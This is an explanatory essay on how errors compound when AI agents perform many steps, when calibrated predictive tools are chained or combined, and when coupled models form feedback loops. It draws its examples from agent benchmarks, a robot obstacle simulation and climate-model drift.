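Some errors can't be usefully measured by size. An AI agent building a predictive tool may read the wrong column of a file, confuse local time with universal time, or fit the model correctly but save an old version. Each step is either right or wrong, and one wrong step can ruin the result.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps fail independently, the chance that all *t* steps succeed is *pᵗ*. At 95% per step, a chain of 20 steps succeeds only 36% of the time. If the agent catches and repairs 80% of its failures, only 1% of steps remain wrong, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises to 82%.

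| Share of failures repaired | Chance that 20 steps succeed | Chance that 100 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 49% | 3% |
| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same arithmetic makes small improvements in per-step accuracy valuable. If *p* is the chance of completing each step correctly, the number of steps a system can complete half of the time is log(0.5) / log(*p*). That is about 14 steps at 95% per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. The paper states that this formula assumes every step has the same independent chance of success and the system never corrects itself.

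### Do the steps fail independently?

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a very simple task. They gave language models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked the models to keep a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first word. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake more than half the time within 15 turns.

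The chance of success at each step fell as the task continued. To find out why, the researchers inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record contained more old ones. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem, so the effect may matter less for current agents.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rates software tasks by how long they take human experts, then estimates the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half of the time. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a simple theory that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a task would take a human. Under that theory, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 80% becomes 64%.

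Newer data do not fit a constant failure rate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's data file, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half of the time on tasks of about 12 hours. A constant rate would imply 80% success on tasks of almost 4 hours, but the estimate is about 70 minutes, with a wide uncertainty range of 27 to 170 minutes. In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton found that every model he studied did worse on short tasks than a constant rate implied, and better on long ones.

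*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the average failure rate fall at later steps, even if the rate within each task is constant. Ord's conclusion that agents become less likely to fail as a task continues therefore does not follow from that pattern. For example, suppose half of all tasks have a 99% chance of success at each step and the other half have a 91% chance. The average is 95%, but the chance of completing 20 steps is 48%, compared with 36% if every task had a 95% chance at each step. The average failure rate falls from 5% at the first step to about 2.3% after 20, only because most of the hard tasks have already failed.

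Zhao then measured the effect of length. In one experiment, the language model Qwen3-8B had to carry out a chain of small calculations in which each answer was the input to the next. Zhao gave it 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran each version eight times. The model got all 24 shared steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments, one with a different model, also found lower accuracy on the shared steps when the chain was longer.

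Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct answer to step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task. This suggests that in a chain of tools, passing on a verified result can stop old errors and may also let the next tool start afresh. The evidence comes from two small open models and one artificial type of task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents that write software.

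Tasks can interfere even when none depends on another's answer. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) selected questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when a prompt contained ten difficult science questions. The models reasoned less about each question as the number grew, and accuracy fell most on questions that needed long reasoning. An agent's success rate on single steps may therefore overestimate how well it will do when it handles many at once.

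How much errors grow also depends on the kind of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) analyzed 23,392 runs by ten open models on tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Scores included partial credit for unfinished work. As tasks became longer, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing, so no single failure rate per minute could describe both.

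The 36% figure for 20 steps is therefore a baseline rather than a forecast. A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the true figure higher, while the extra load of a longer task makes it lower. Finding out which effect is larger requires measuring each agent on each type of work.

### How much can repair achieve?

Checking every step can keep errors from building up along a chain. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single mistake would have spoiled it. Their system asked for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It also threw out responses with warning signs such as bad formatting, which tend to accompany other mistakes.

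Their formula for the simplest case, with one right answer and one wrong one, shows why this works. If each vote is right 95% of the time and the winner needs a lead of three, the wrong answer wins about once in 6,860 steps. The chance of completing 20 steps without an error rises from 36% with one vote per step to 99.7%. With a lead of six, an attempt at the million-step puzzle would succeed about 98% of the time.

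But voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one and the votes don't share a mistake. The puzzle suits voting unusually well because each step is tiny and has one exact answer. Choosing which weather records to use in a demand tool has no exact answer, and an agent may make the same poor choice in all of ten attempts.

Repeated runs of an agent can fail on the same tasks. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday office work with simulated colleagues. The best agent, Astra 6.2 max, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. If every run of every task independently had that chance of success, all three runs of a task would succeed 32% of the time, and at least one would succeed 97% of the time. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, the actual figures were 50% and 84%. The agent solved some tasks reliably and failed others every time, so repeated attempts solved fewer tasks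 than they would have if the runs were independent.

An agent can also have the information it needs to correct an error and not use it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, and none of the responses removed the error.

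The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often agents repair their errors in general. An AI model did the classification, though the researchers compared its findings with human labels for most of the runs. Even so, these runs are a reason not to treat the detection rate as the repair rate. To reach the 80% in the table, an agent has to notice most of its errors and remove them from the work it passes on.

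## Why can a chain of well-calibrated tools be badly calibrated?

Even a chain with modest errors can mislead its users if the interval around the final prediction is too narrow. Developers usually check each tool's calibration separately, which doesn't show how the tools' errors combine. The final interval can be too narrow because the last tool ignores the uncertainty in its input, the tools' errors depend on one another, the tools share a bias, or each tool understates its own spread.

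To compare these faults, suppose that each stage of a simple chain adds its own error to the final prediction, and that these errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are unrelated and unbiased, the total error after *n* stages has a standard deviation of √*n*, and the correct 95% interval is the prediction ± 1.96√*n*. The table shows how often the outcome would fall inside an interval labeled 95% under each of the four faults. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

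| Fault | 1 stage | 3 stages | 5 stages | 9 stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last tool counts only its own error | 95% | 74% | 62% | 49% |
| Every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.1 | 95% | 93% | 90% | 86% |
| Every tool has a bias of +0.3 | 94% | 92% | 90% | 85% |
| Every tool understates its spread by 20% | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |

### Uncertainty that the last tool ignores

Suppose a developer tests the last tool with correct inputs, finds errors with a standard deviation of 1, and sets its 95% interval at ± 1.96. The interval is correct for that test. But in a three-stage chain, the input already contains the errors of two earlier tools, so the true standard deviation is √3, or 1.73. The same interval is now only ± 1.13 standard deviations, which covers 74% of cases. An electricity supplier would have this problem if its price tool treated forecast demand as measured demand.

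Coverage falls further when more of the total error comes from upstream. It falls to 92% if the upstream errors together have half the spread of the last tool's own error, and to 62% if they have twice the spread.

*Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (Gong, Yao and colleagues, 2023) measured this fault in two human-built, two-stage systems. One was a simulation. The other used photographs of building interiors. An upstream tool estimated the distance to every point in a photograph, and a downstream tool used those distances to predict how much two views overlapped. The researchers trained and calibrated the downstream tool on true distances, then connected it to the upstream tool. They set the downstream tool's intervals using two versions of conformal prediction, which derives interval widths from past errors.

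| Calibration of the 90% intervals | Coverage in the simulation | Coverage with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream tool alone, version 1 | 74.6% | 27.5% |
| Downstream tool alone, version 2 | 71.1% | 19.6% |
| Whole system, using true final answers | 89.8% | 90.9% |

The simulation results are close to what simple arithmetic gives. The whole-system intervals were 1.41 times as wide as those from version 1, the ratio we would expect if the two stages contributed equal, unrelated errors. In that case, a 90% interval that leaves out the upstream error should cover 75.5% of outcomes, close to the 74.6% that Gong and colleagues found.

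Version 1 already adjusted for the difference in pattern between estimated and true distances. This did not help much because the adjustment still compared the downstream tool's output with the right answer for the distances it received. If those distances are wrong, even a perfect downstream tool will give the wrong answer for the actual rooms.

With photographs, the whole-system intervals had an average width of 1.14, about three and a half times the width from version 1. If the overlap runs from 0 to 1, as such ratios normally do, an interval of that width is wider than the full range of possible answers. A user could therefore have seen from correctly calibrated intervals that the system's predictions were nearly useless, but not from the narrow ones. The experiment covers only one real system and images from ten buildings, and ignoring the distance estimator's uncertainty would matter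 less if the estimator were more accurate.

### Errors that move together

A program that does include upstream uncertainty still has to know how the errors relate. Correlation, written *ρ*, measures this on a scale from −1 to +1. It is positive if two errors tend to have the same sign, negative if they tend to have opposite signs, and zero if neither error helps to predict the other in a straight-line way. The variance, or squared standard deviation, of the sum of two errors is

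σ₁² + σ₂² + 2*ρ*σ₁σ₂

The last part is the covariance term. If both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 1.41 when *ρ* is zero, 2 when *ρ* is +1, and zero when *ρ* is −1, because the errors then cancel exactly.

In a long chain, even weak correlations between the tools' errors matter because every pair of tools adds a covariance term. Five tools form 10 pairs, but 30 tools form 435. If the correlation between every pair is 0.1, a 95% interval that assumes no correlation covers 94% of outcomes for two tools but only 68% for 30.

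Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, measured what happens when a program assumes that there is no correlation. In a simulation, a robot has to predict where a moving obstacle will be in three seconds. One tool estimates the obstacle's position and another its velocity, and the robot's software calculates the future position as position + 3 × velocity. The two estimators work side by side rather than one after the other, but their errors add up in the same way as in a chain. The variance of the predicted position's error is

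σ² = σ*ₚ*² + *H*²σ*ᵥ*² + 2*Hρ*σ*ₚ*σ*ᵥ*

where σ*ₚ* is the standard deviation of the position error (0.30 m), σ*ᵥ* is that of the velocity error (0.20 m/s), and *H* is the time ahead (3 s). The first two terms add up to 0.45, and the covariance term is 0.36*ρ*. Each tool can supply its own standard deviation, but neither can supply *ρ*. Software that assumes *ρ* = 0 always calculates a standard deviation of √0.45, or 0.67 m.

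Baral varied *ρ* while keeping each estimator equally well calibrated, and tested 300,000 predictions at each setting. In a second experiment, the robot drove along a six-meter path while an obstacle crossed it. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot calculated the risk of a collision and moved on only if that risk was below 5%. Baral ran 30,000 trials for each setting, once with software that assumed no correlation and once with software that used the true correlation.

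| True correlation | True standard deviation | Coverage of 95% interval, assuming no correlation | Collisions per 10,000 trials, assuming no correlation | Collisions per 10,000 trials, using the true correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.35 m | 99.98% | 1.7 | 164.0 |
| 0 | 0.67 m | 94.99% | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| +0.9 | 0.88 m | 86.46% | 39.7 | 8.7 |

When the correlation was strong and positive, the robot that ignored it was overconfident and had 4.6 times as many collisions. The effect was in the same direction with risk limits of 1% and 10%.

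With strong negative correlation, the calibrated robot had far more collisions than the miscalibrated one. The miscalibrated robot overestimated its uncertainty, so it stopped more often, for an average of 10.9 time steps per trial compared with the calibrated robot's 6.7. Baral attributes its low collision rate to this excessive caution. The calibrated robot correctly estimated that its predictions were precise and used more of the 5% risk that its rule allowed. Calibration makes a risk estimate correct, but an operator who wants fewer collisions must also set a lower risk limit.

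### Why no formula can fill the gap

Baral also proves that no formula can solve the problem using only what each tool supplies. Two situations can have the same individual error distributions but different correlations, and therefore different true final distributions. A program that receives only the individual distributions must produce the same final distribution in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one of them. The proof does not assume that the errors are normally distributed.

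The same problem affects probabilities. Suppose two calibrated tools both predict a 70% chance of a price spike. If they use the same information, the true chance is 70%. Now suppose one tool uses only the weather and the other only the state of a large power station. Cold weather and a station failure each occur half of the time, independently. The chance of a spike is 90% if both occur, 50% if one does, and 10% if neither does.

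Each tool is still calibrated. When the weather is cold, the weather tool correctly gives a 70% chance of a spike, which is the average of 90% if the power station also fails and 50% if it doesn't. The power station tool likewise gives 70% when the station fails. But when both tools give 70%, a spike follows 90% of the time, so a program that averages the two predictions would output 70% and be badly underconfident.

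*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) gives the general condition under which combining calibrated forecasts preserves calibration, and shows that simple averaging can produce a miscalibrated forecast. It also shows that the program can still give a calibrated answer if it keeps the predictions separate and uses the probability of the event for each combination of them. Estimating these probabilities requires past cases in which both tools made predictions and the outcome is known.

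Baral's evidence comes from a simulation with two estimators, normal errors and a fixed correlation. The largest effects occur at correlations of ±0.9, and the formula implies that a correlation of +0.3 would lower coverage only to about 92%. Baral presents the study as a demonstration of the mechanism, not a measurement of real robots, where the correlation may change with the surroundings. The proof is more general than the simulation and shows that calibrating each estimator individually cannot guarantee a calibrated composite, but it doesn't show how large the miscalibration will be in practice.

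### When errors cancel

Climate science offers a real example of errors that offset one another. Heat is more dangerous in humid air because sweat evaporates more slowly, so measures of heat stress combine temperature with humidity. Fischer and Knutti (2014), in *Robust joint projections for humidity and temperature extremes*, found that climate models that project more warming also project a larger fall in relative humidity. The uncertainty about heat stress is therefore much smaller than if errors in temperature and humidity were independent. The effect is strongest in continental interiors in the subtropics and middle latitudes. Fischer and Knutti also found that the models' errors for the present climate largely cancel in the same way.

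In *Global Heat Wave Hazard Considering Humidity Effects during the 21st Century*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in 19 climate models, which disagreed less about heat stress than about temperature or humidity. One possible reason is that land warms faster than the oceans that supply its moisture, so water vapor over land does not keep up with the temperature.

Applying their heat-stress formula to two invented models shows the cancellation. One model projects a temperature of 32 °C and a relative humidity of 50%, and the other projects 34 °C and 42%. The table gives the heat-stress index in °C for every combination of temperature and humidity.

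| | 50% humidity | 42% humidity |
|---|---|---|
| 32 °C | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| 34 °C | 33.6 | 32.0 |

The two models' own projections give 31.4 °C and 32.0 °C, a difference of 0.6 °C. If a program treated temperature and humidity as independent, it would also mix one model's temperature with the other's humidity, and the results would run from 29.9 °C to 33.6 °C, a range more than six times as wide. Each input would have the correct range, but the composite would be badly underconfident.

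Correcting each input separately does not guarantee a better composite. Zscheischler, Fischer and Lange (2019), in *The effect of univariate bias adjustment on multivariate hazard estimates*, took temperature and humidity from 29 climate simulations and adjusted each variable until its distribution matched past observations. This reduced the error in heat stress, which combines the two, at most locations. But the error in the 90th percentile of heat stress grew at about 15% of locations, and the error in the 95th percentile grew at about 18%.

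The correction was most likely to fail where the original temperature bias was small and the model got the correlation between temperature and humidity wrong. A measure of fire risk had fewer problems because it depends mostly on humidity. Zscheischler and colleagues recommend methods that correct the relationship between the inputs as well as the inputs themselves. The results imply that a developer who recalibrates any tool in a chain of predictive tools should retest the chain's combined output.

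Errors that offset each other may also do so only some of the time. *Projected population exposure to dangerous heat stress around Lake Victoria* (Ramon, Heaviside and colleagues, 2025) used a climate model that was 0.6 to 1.9 °C too warm at the weather stations they checked, and also too dry. At high levels of heat stress, a 4% drop in relative humidity offsets about 1 °C of extra warmth, so the two errors partly cancel. But sometimes the model is too warm without being too dry. It can then overestimate heat stress by about as much as it overestimates temperature, and an average over many days could hide this.

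### Bias that every tool shares

When every tool's bias is in the same direction, the total bias grows faster than the random error, so coverage falls as the chain gets longer. Suppose each tool has a bias of 0.3 standard deviations. After nine stages, the total bias is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 and the random spread is √9 = 3. The bias is then 0.9 times the spread, which reduces coverage to 85%. After 25 stages, coverage would be 68%.

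The harm comes from the tools' biases sharing a direction. If each bias were equally likely to be upward or downward, independently of the others, the biases would mostly cancel, and average coverage over many such chains would stay at about 94%, however long the chains were. Tools may be more likely to share a direction of bias if the same AI system wrote them.

Checking a single tool's average error is a much better way to find this fault than testing its coverage. A bias of 0.3 lowers coverage from 95% to 94%, and a developer would need roughly 1,800 cases to distinguish the two reliably. About 45 cases would usually be enough to show that the average error differs from zero.

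Shared bias and dependence are closely related. *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data* shows that when an unknown offset affects all of an instrument's measurements, the correlation between two of them is close to 0 if the offset is small compared with the random errors, and close to 1 if it is much larger. If the offset's standard deviation is one-third of the random error's, the correlation is 0.1. This explains why a bias of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.1 reduce a chain's coverage by almost the same amount.

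A supplier can subtract an offset that is the same every day. But if three electricity tools all overestimate on some days and all underestimate on others, their average errors may be zero, so there is no fixed offset to subtract. The supplier then has to widen the final interval to allow for the correlation.

A shared error can also be harmless or even useful, depending on what the downstream tool calculates. If a temperature forecast is 2 °C too warm at every hour, the predicted fall between evening and midnight is still correct. *Analog Electronic Computation of Stellar Structure* (2026) describes a similar benefit in the design of an electronic circuit that models stars. The predicted uncertainty in the ratio of two results was 0.0976% if each came from a separately calibrated circuit board, but 0.0517% if they shared the main calibration settings. The shared part of the error largely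 canceled in the ratio, though it would not have canceled in a sum.

### Intervals that start out too narrow

Sometimes the individual tools are not well calibrated. If every tool's stated standard deviation is 0.8 when the true value is 1, a program that combines them correctly will calculate 0.8√*n* instead of √*n* for a chain of *n* tools. The final interval is 20% too narrow, like each tool's own interval, and covers 88% of outcomes whatever the value of *n*. This assumes that the errors are independent and unbiased.

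If only one of five equal tools has this fault, the others dilute it, and the final interval still covers about 94% of outcomes. But if the faulty tool contributes most of the total error, because its own errors are large or because later tools amplify them, the final interval will be almost as overconfident as that tool.

Overconfidence in individual tools is easier to find than the other faults because an ordinary calibration test reveals it, but it still makes the other faults worse. In a nine-stage chain, understating every spread by 20% alone reduces coverage to 88%, ignoring a correlation of 0.1 alone reduces it to 86%, and doing both reduces it to 76%.

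One fault can also mask another. Suppose the nine tools in this chain overstated their spreads by 34% instead. That would almost exactly compensate for ignoring the correlation, and the final interval would cover about 95% of outcomes. If a developer then corrected each tool's spread but still ignored the correlation, the final interval would become too narrow, and its coverage would fall to 86%.

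### What the downstream user needs to know

A user who receives a 95% interval needs to know which errors it covers. If the developer set the interval using correct inputs, it covers only the last tool's own error. *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline* (Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the link between two tools as a contract, in which any guarantee about the downstream tool's output depends on the upstream tool's uncertainty being well calibrated.

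Their method turns a limit on composite failures into a limit on upstream calibration error. It adds up the chance of failure at each level of calibration error, weighted by how often that level occurs. Suppose a composite fails 1% of the time when the upstream tool is well calibrated and 20% of the time when it is badly calibrated. The overall failure rate then stays below 3% only if the upstream tool is badly calibrated in no more than about one case in ten. A supplier could write this figure into its requirements for the tool if it has enough data to estimate the two failure rates.

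The user also has to know whether the calibration holds in the conditions that matter. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the example of a medical tool that is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a particular medical history, a group too small to affect the overall score much. Similarly, a demand tool with 60% coverage on the coldest 5% of evenings and about 97% on the rest would still have 95% coverage over the whole year. A price tool that warns of spikes would depend on its forecasts for those cold evenings. Multicalibration, a stricter standard, requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many chosen groups as well as overall.

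To account for dependence between the tools' errors, the user needs records of those errors in the same cases. The user cannot tell whether two tools fail together by comparing one developer's errors from January with another's from July. Baral suggests recording the errors side by side under each set of operating conditions, and checking them again when conditions change. In the obstacle simulation, 250 such cases were enough to bring coverage within two percentage points of the target in over 92% of repeated attempts.

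A limit on the correlation is useful even without shared records. If the robot's designers could be sure that *ρ* lay between −0.3 and +0.3, the standard deviation of the predicted position would lie between 0.58 and 0.75 m. If they knew nothing about *ρ*, the safe choice would be to assume the maximum, 0.90 m. Using that maximum prevented overconfidence but made the robot stop much more often when the errors canceled.

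The most informative record compares the composite's final intervals with what happened. It takes about 400 shared cases to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 between two tools from zero. But in a nine-stage chain with that correlation between every pair, about seven outcomes in 50 would fall outside the final 95% interval, instead of two or three. An electricity supplier could collect 50 daily outcomes in less than two months.

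## What happens when the tools form a loop?

In a loop, an error returns to the tool that made it. The tool then adds a new error and sends both around again. The result depends mainly on the loop gain, the fraction of an error that remains after one trip around the loop.

### One equation for two tools

Let *x* be the error in the first tool's output and *y* the error in the second tool's. The first tool multiplies the error it receives by *a* and adds its own error, *e*₁. The second tool multiplies by *b* and adds *e*₂:

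*x* = *a·y* + *e*₁

*y* = *b·x* + *e*₂

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x* = *ab·x* + *a·e*₂ + *e*₁. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*e*₁ + *a·e*₂) / (1 − *ab*)

The top line is the error the two tools would produce in a chain with no return path. The loop divides that error by 1 − *ab*, where *ab* is the loop gain. The factors *a* and *b* resemble the elasticities of a chain, but they relate absolute errors instead of percentage errors.

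| Loop gain | The error is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.53 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

With a gain of 0.5, the error comes back at half its size, then a quarter, then an eighth, so the total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) is twice the original error. With a negative gain, the error comes back with the opposite sign and partly cancels itself. When the gain is near 1, the total is very sensitive to its exact value. A developer who estimates a gain of 0.9 when it is really 0.95 will expect half the error that actually occurs.

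A loop also makes errors that started out unrelated depend on each other. If *a* and *b* are both 0.7, and *e*₁ and *e*₂ are unrelated and have the same spread, *x* and *y* have a correlation of 0.94, because each now contains both errors.

On the invented electricity price curve from the first section, the price rises by about €9 for each extra gigawatt near 30 GW. Suppose factories close the loop by using 0.05 GW less for each extra euro in the forecast price. The loop gain is then 9 × −0.05 = −0.45, and an error of 1 GW in the demand tool shrinks to 0.69 GW.

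Between 31 and 35 GW the price climbs by about €24.50 per gigawatt, so the gain is about −1.2. The formula still gives a smaller error, but this result holds only if a program solves both equations together. If the tools run alternately, each using the other's latest output, every correction is larger than the error it corrects. The demand forecast then swings between too high and too low, more widely each time, until it reaches a flatter part of the price curve.

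### Many steps around the loop

Climate simulations work in steps, and each step starts from the result of the previous one. Suppose each step keeps a share *g* of the existing error and adds a constant bias *c*. After *n* steps, the error is *c*(1 − *gⁿ*)/(1 − *g*), or *n·c* if *g* is 1. The table shows this error for a bias of 0.1 °C per step.

| Share of the error kept | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
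|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 °C | 0.20 °C | settles at 0.2 °C |
| 0.9 | 0.65 °C | 0.99 °C | settles at 1 °C |
| 1 | 1 °C | 5 °C | grows steadily without limit |
| 1.1 | 1.6 °C | 116 °C | grows ever faster |

As in a chain, bias builds up more than random error. If each step keeps 0.9 of the error, a constant bias eventually grows to ten times its original size, but the spread of unrelated random errors grows to only 2.3 times.

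Short tests can therefore miss a serious fault. A century contains about 146,000 six-hour steps. A bias of one ten-thousandth of a degree per step would be too small to notice in a weather forecast, but if nothing damped it, it would add up to almost 15 °C over that time.

### Why coupled climate models drifted

Climate modelers ran into this problem in the late 1960s, when they began connecting models of the atmosphere and the ocean. An atmosphere model running alone takes its sea temperatures from observations, so its errors can't affect the temperatures it receives. Once it is connected to an ocean model, an error in the heat it passes to the ocean changes the sea temperature, which then changes the modeled atmosphere.

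According to the IPCC's 2007 history of these models, an imbalance in the heat, water or momentum crossing the sea surface could push the simulation into an unrealistic state even if it was far too small to measure. Salinity errors were especially troublesome because nothing directly corrects them. Water that is too warm loses more heat to the air, but water that is too salty does not receive more rain. In the table's terms, the share is below 1 for temperature errors and close to 1 for salinity errors.

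The 2001 report of IPCC Working Group I describes two phases of adjustment. The atmosphere, land, sea ice and upper ocean approach a balance within 5 to 50 years. Small leftover imbalances then change the deep ocean over centuries or millennia. Modelers usually call this second phase climate drift.

From the late 1980s, many modelers counteracted the drift with flux adjustments. These were fixed amounts of heat, fresh water and sometimes momentum that they added at the sea surface to keep the simulated climate near the observed one. The adjustments corresponded to no physical process and were often as large as the average yearly exchanges the models calculated.

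Critics objected that the adjustments hid the models' errors and might distort their response to greenhouse gases. The two-tool equation shows how this can happen. Suppose the real loop gain is 0.5 but a model has a gain of 0.7. A fixed adjustment can cancel the model's bias and reproduce today's temperature exactly, but it leaves the gain unchanged. If extra greenhouse gas then adds 1 °C of direct warming, the real climate warms by 2 °C and the model by 3.3 °C.

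Models without the adjustments also had problems. In the mid-1990s, they misrepresented basic features such as the strength of the North Atlantic's overturning circulation. Sea ice reflects sunlight, so a model with too little of it may also respond wrongly to warming. Adjusted and unadjusted versions of the same model responded differently, but the IPCC could not tell whether the adjustments or the uncorrected errors were responsible.

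Better component models eventually removed much of the need for flux adjustments. By 2001, about half of the coupled models that the IPCC assessed used none. One of them, the British model HadCM3, had sea temperature errors that were mostly below 2 °C and kept a stable pattern for several centuries. The IPCC linked this success to improvements in both the atmosphere and ocean models, which better simulated how heat moves around the planet. Skeptics replied that modelers had tuned uncertain settings for sunlight and heat radiation until the totals balanced, and that this amounted to a hidden flux adjustment.

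Some drift remains today. In *HClimRep-Ocean*, Nowak, Koldunov and colleagues (2026) trained an ocean emulator on an AWI-CM3 simulation with constant greenhouse gases. Its average sea surface nevertheless warms by 0.0026 °C a year, or about half a degree over the simulation's 210 years. *Climate Drift in the CMIP3 Models* found that drift was usually small in global averages but more important locally. Its direction varied between models, so averaging across them reduced it.

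Modelers often run a control simulation with no change in greenhouse gases and subtract its drift from their results. *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE* does this year by year and notes that, because the control run also fluctuates naturally, the subtraction puts the same random fluctuations into every experiment that uses that run.

### SamudrACE: two learned models trained together

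Researchers now build similar loops from emulators trained on the output of physical climate models. People designed the emulators described here, so they are not AI-built in the sense of the first section.

*SamudrACE* (Duncan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) joins an atmosphere emulator, ACE2, to an ocean emulator, Samudra. ACE2 takes 20 steps of six hours each. The program averages the heat, water and wind stress that ACE2 predicts at the sea surface over those five days, and Samudra uses the averages to take one five-day step. Samudra then returns new sea temperatures and sea ice to ACE2. Together, the two emulators have nearly 600 million adjustable weights, and they were trained on 155 years of output from a physical model, CM4.

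The researchers first trained each emulator alone, with correct inputs from CM4. When they connected the two, the typical error in the long-term pattern of surface temperature was 2.27 °C. They then continued training Samudra inside the loop while leaving ACE2 unchanged, and the error fell to 0.36 °C. Much of that improvement came from a single pass through the training data. Finally, they trained both emulators together.

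The finished system ran stably for 200 simulated years from each of five starting points. Over a 40-year test period, its biases were about as large as those of the separate emulators when given correct inputs. It also produced El Niño events, the irregular warmings of the tropical Pacific, at CM4's typical interval of about three years. La Niña, the opposite phase, was too weak, with a maximum cooling of 1.6 °C compared with 2.4 °C in CM4. Variations lasting more than four years were also too weak.

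Part of the original 2.27 °C error came from a timing mismatch between the emulators rather than from either one's predictions. CM4's ocean data were five-day averages, and the researchers had dated each average at the end of its period instead of the middle. ACE2 was therefore trained on ocean conditions that were 2.5 days out of step with those it received in the loop. Correcting the dates removed the large sea temperature biases before any joint training. So part of the improvement from 2.27 to 0.36 °C came from fixing a mismatch that better data preparation could have avoided.

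A loop can also work well globally but fail in one region. In *Stochastic Emulation of a Fully Coupled Preindustrial E3SMv3 Simulation*, Wu, Duncan and colleagues (2026) trained a version of SamudrACE on a different physical model, with random variation in the atmosphere, and ran it for 500 years. Its typical surface temperature bias was 0.62 °C, smaller than the physical model's 1.13 °C bias against observations. But in the Nordic Seas, the sea temperature error rose from 0.15 °C for the ocean emulator alone to 2.1 °C in the loop.

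Wu and colleagues trace this to the edge of the sea ice. When the ocean emulator ran alone, correct weather data kept pulling a misplaced ice edge back. In the loop, the misplaced edge changed the heat passing between sea and air, which moved the edge further. A fourteenfold increase would imply a gain of about 0.93 in a simple two-tool loop, but this case is less simple because the ice data came from the atmosphere model and the sea temperatures from the ocean model, and the two disagreed most near the ice edge. The same error appeared in every run, including those with emulators trained from different random starting points, so averaging the runs would not remove it.

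### ACE2-NEMO: a learned atmosphere and a physical ocean

In *ACE2-NEMO*, Antonio, Strommen and colleagues (2026) tried the harder test of connecting ACE2 to NEMO, a physical ocean model, without retraining ACE2. Their version of ACE2 had been trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and had never received data from NEMO.

In early tests, the volume of sea ice grew steadily and sea level fell, by about a meter a year without a correction. One cause was that the model took its river flow from fixed historical averages, so the water evaporating from the ocean did not match the water returning to it. Another was that ACE2's heat flow over ice often went the wrong way, from the colder side to the warmer one.

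Antonio and colleagues made three changes. They forced the world's fresh water to balance at every step, replaced ACE2's heat flows over ice with standard physical formulas, and removed heat flows at icy points near coasts, where the model had been crashing. The first change resembles an old flux adjustment, but it enforces a real physical law. The last is more arbitrary but affected only about 3% of the sea ice by area.

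With these changes, the model ran for at least 100 years with no noticeable global drift. But its El Niño variations, an important part of the climate, were very weak and looked like random noise. In the real Pacific, a change in the temperature difference between east and west alters the winds, which then reinforce the change. The winds in ACE2-NEMO responded too weakly to sustain the cycle, which means the loop gain was too low. A test for drift would not have revealed this problem.

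The model also failed to reproduce recent warming. In simulations with historical levels of carbon dioxide, its air temperature rose realistically until about 1980. After that, its sea surface cooled while the real world kept warming. The immediate cause was that ACE2 simulated too little sunlight reaching the ocean.

### What separates stable loops from drifting ones

The parts don't have to be trained together for the loop to be stable, although SamudrACE and ACE2-NEMO suggest that they do. In *FASST*, Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman (2026) connected a physical ocean model to learned models of the atmosphere and sea ice, which they had trained separately. The simulation warmed at first, then settled after 31 years and stayed stable until it ended at 140 years. Its average sea temperature after settling was within 0.05 °C of the reference model's.

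The design of FASST's atmosphere limits how errors can build up. ACE2 starts each step from its own previous prediction of the weather, so it can carry an error forward by itself. FASST's atmosphere calculates the heat and water exchange directly from sunlight and from current and day-old sea conditions. It keeps no record of its past predictions, so errors can persist only in the ocean and the ice.

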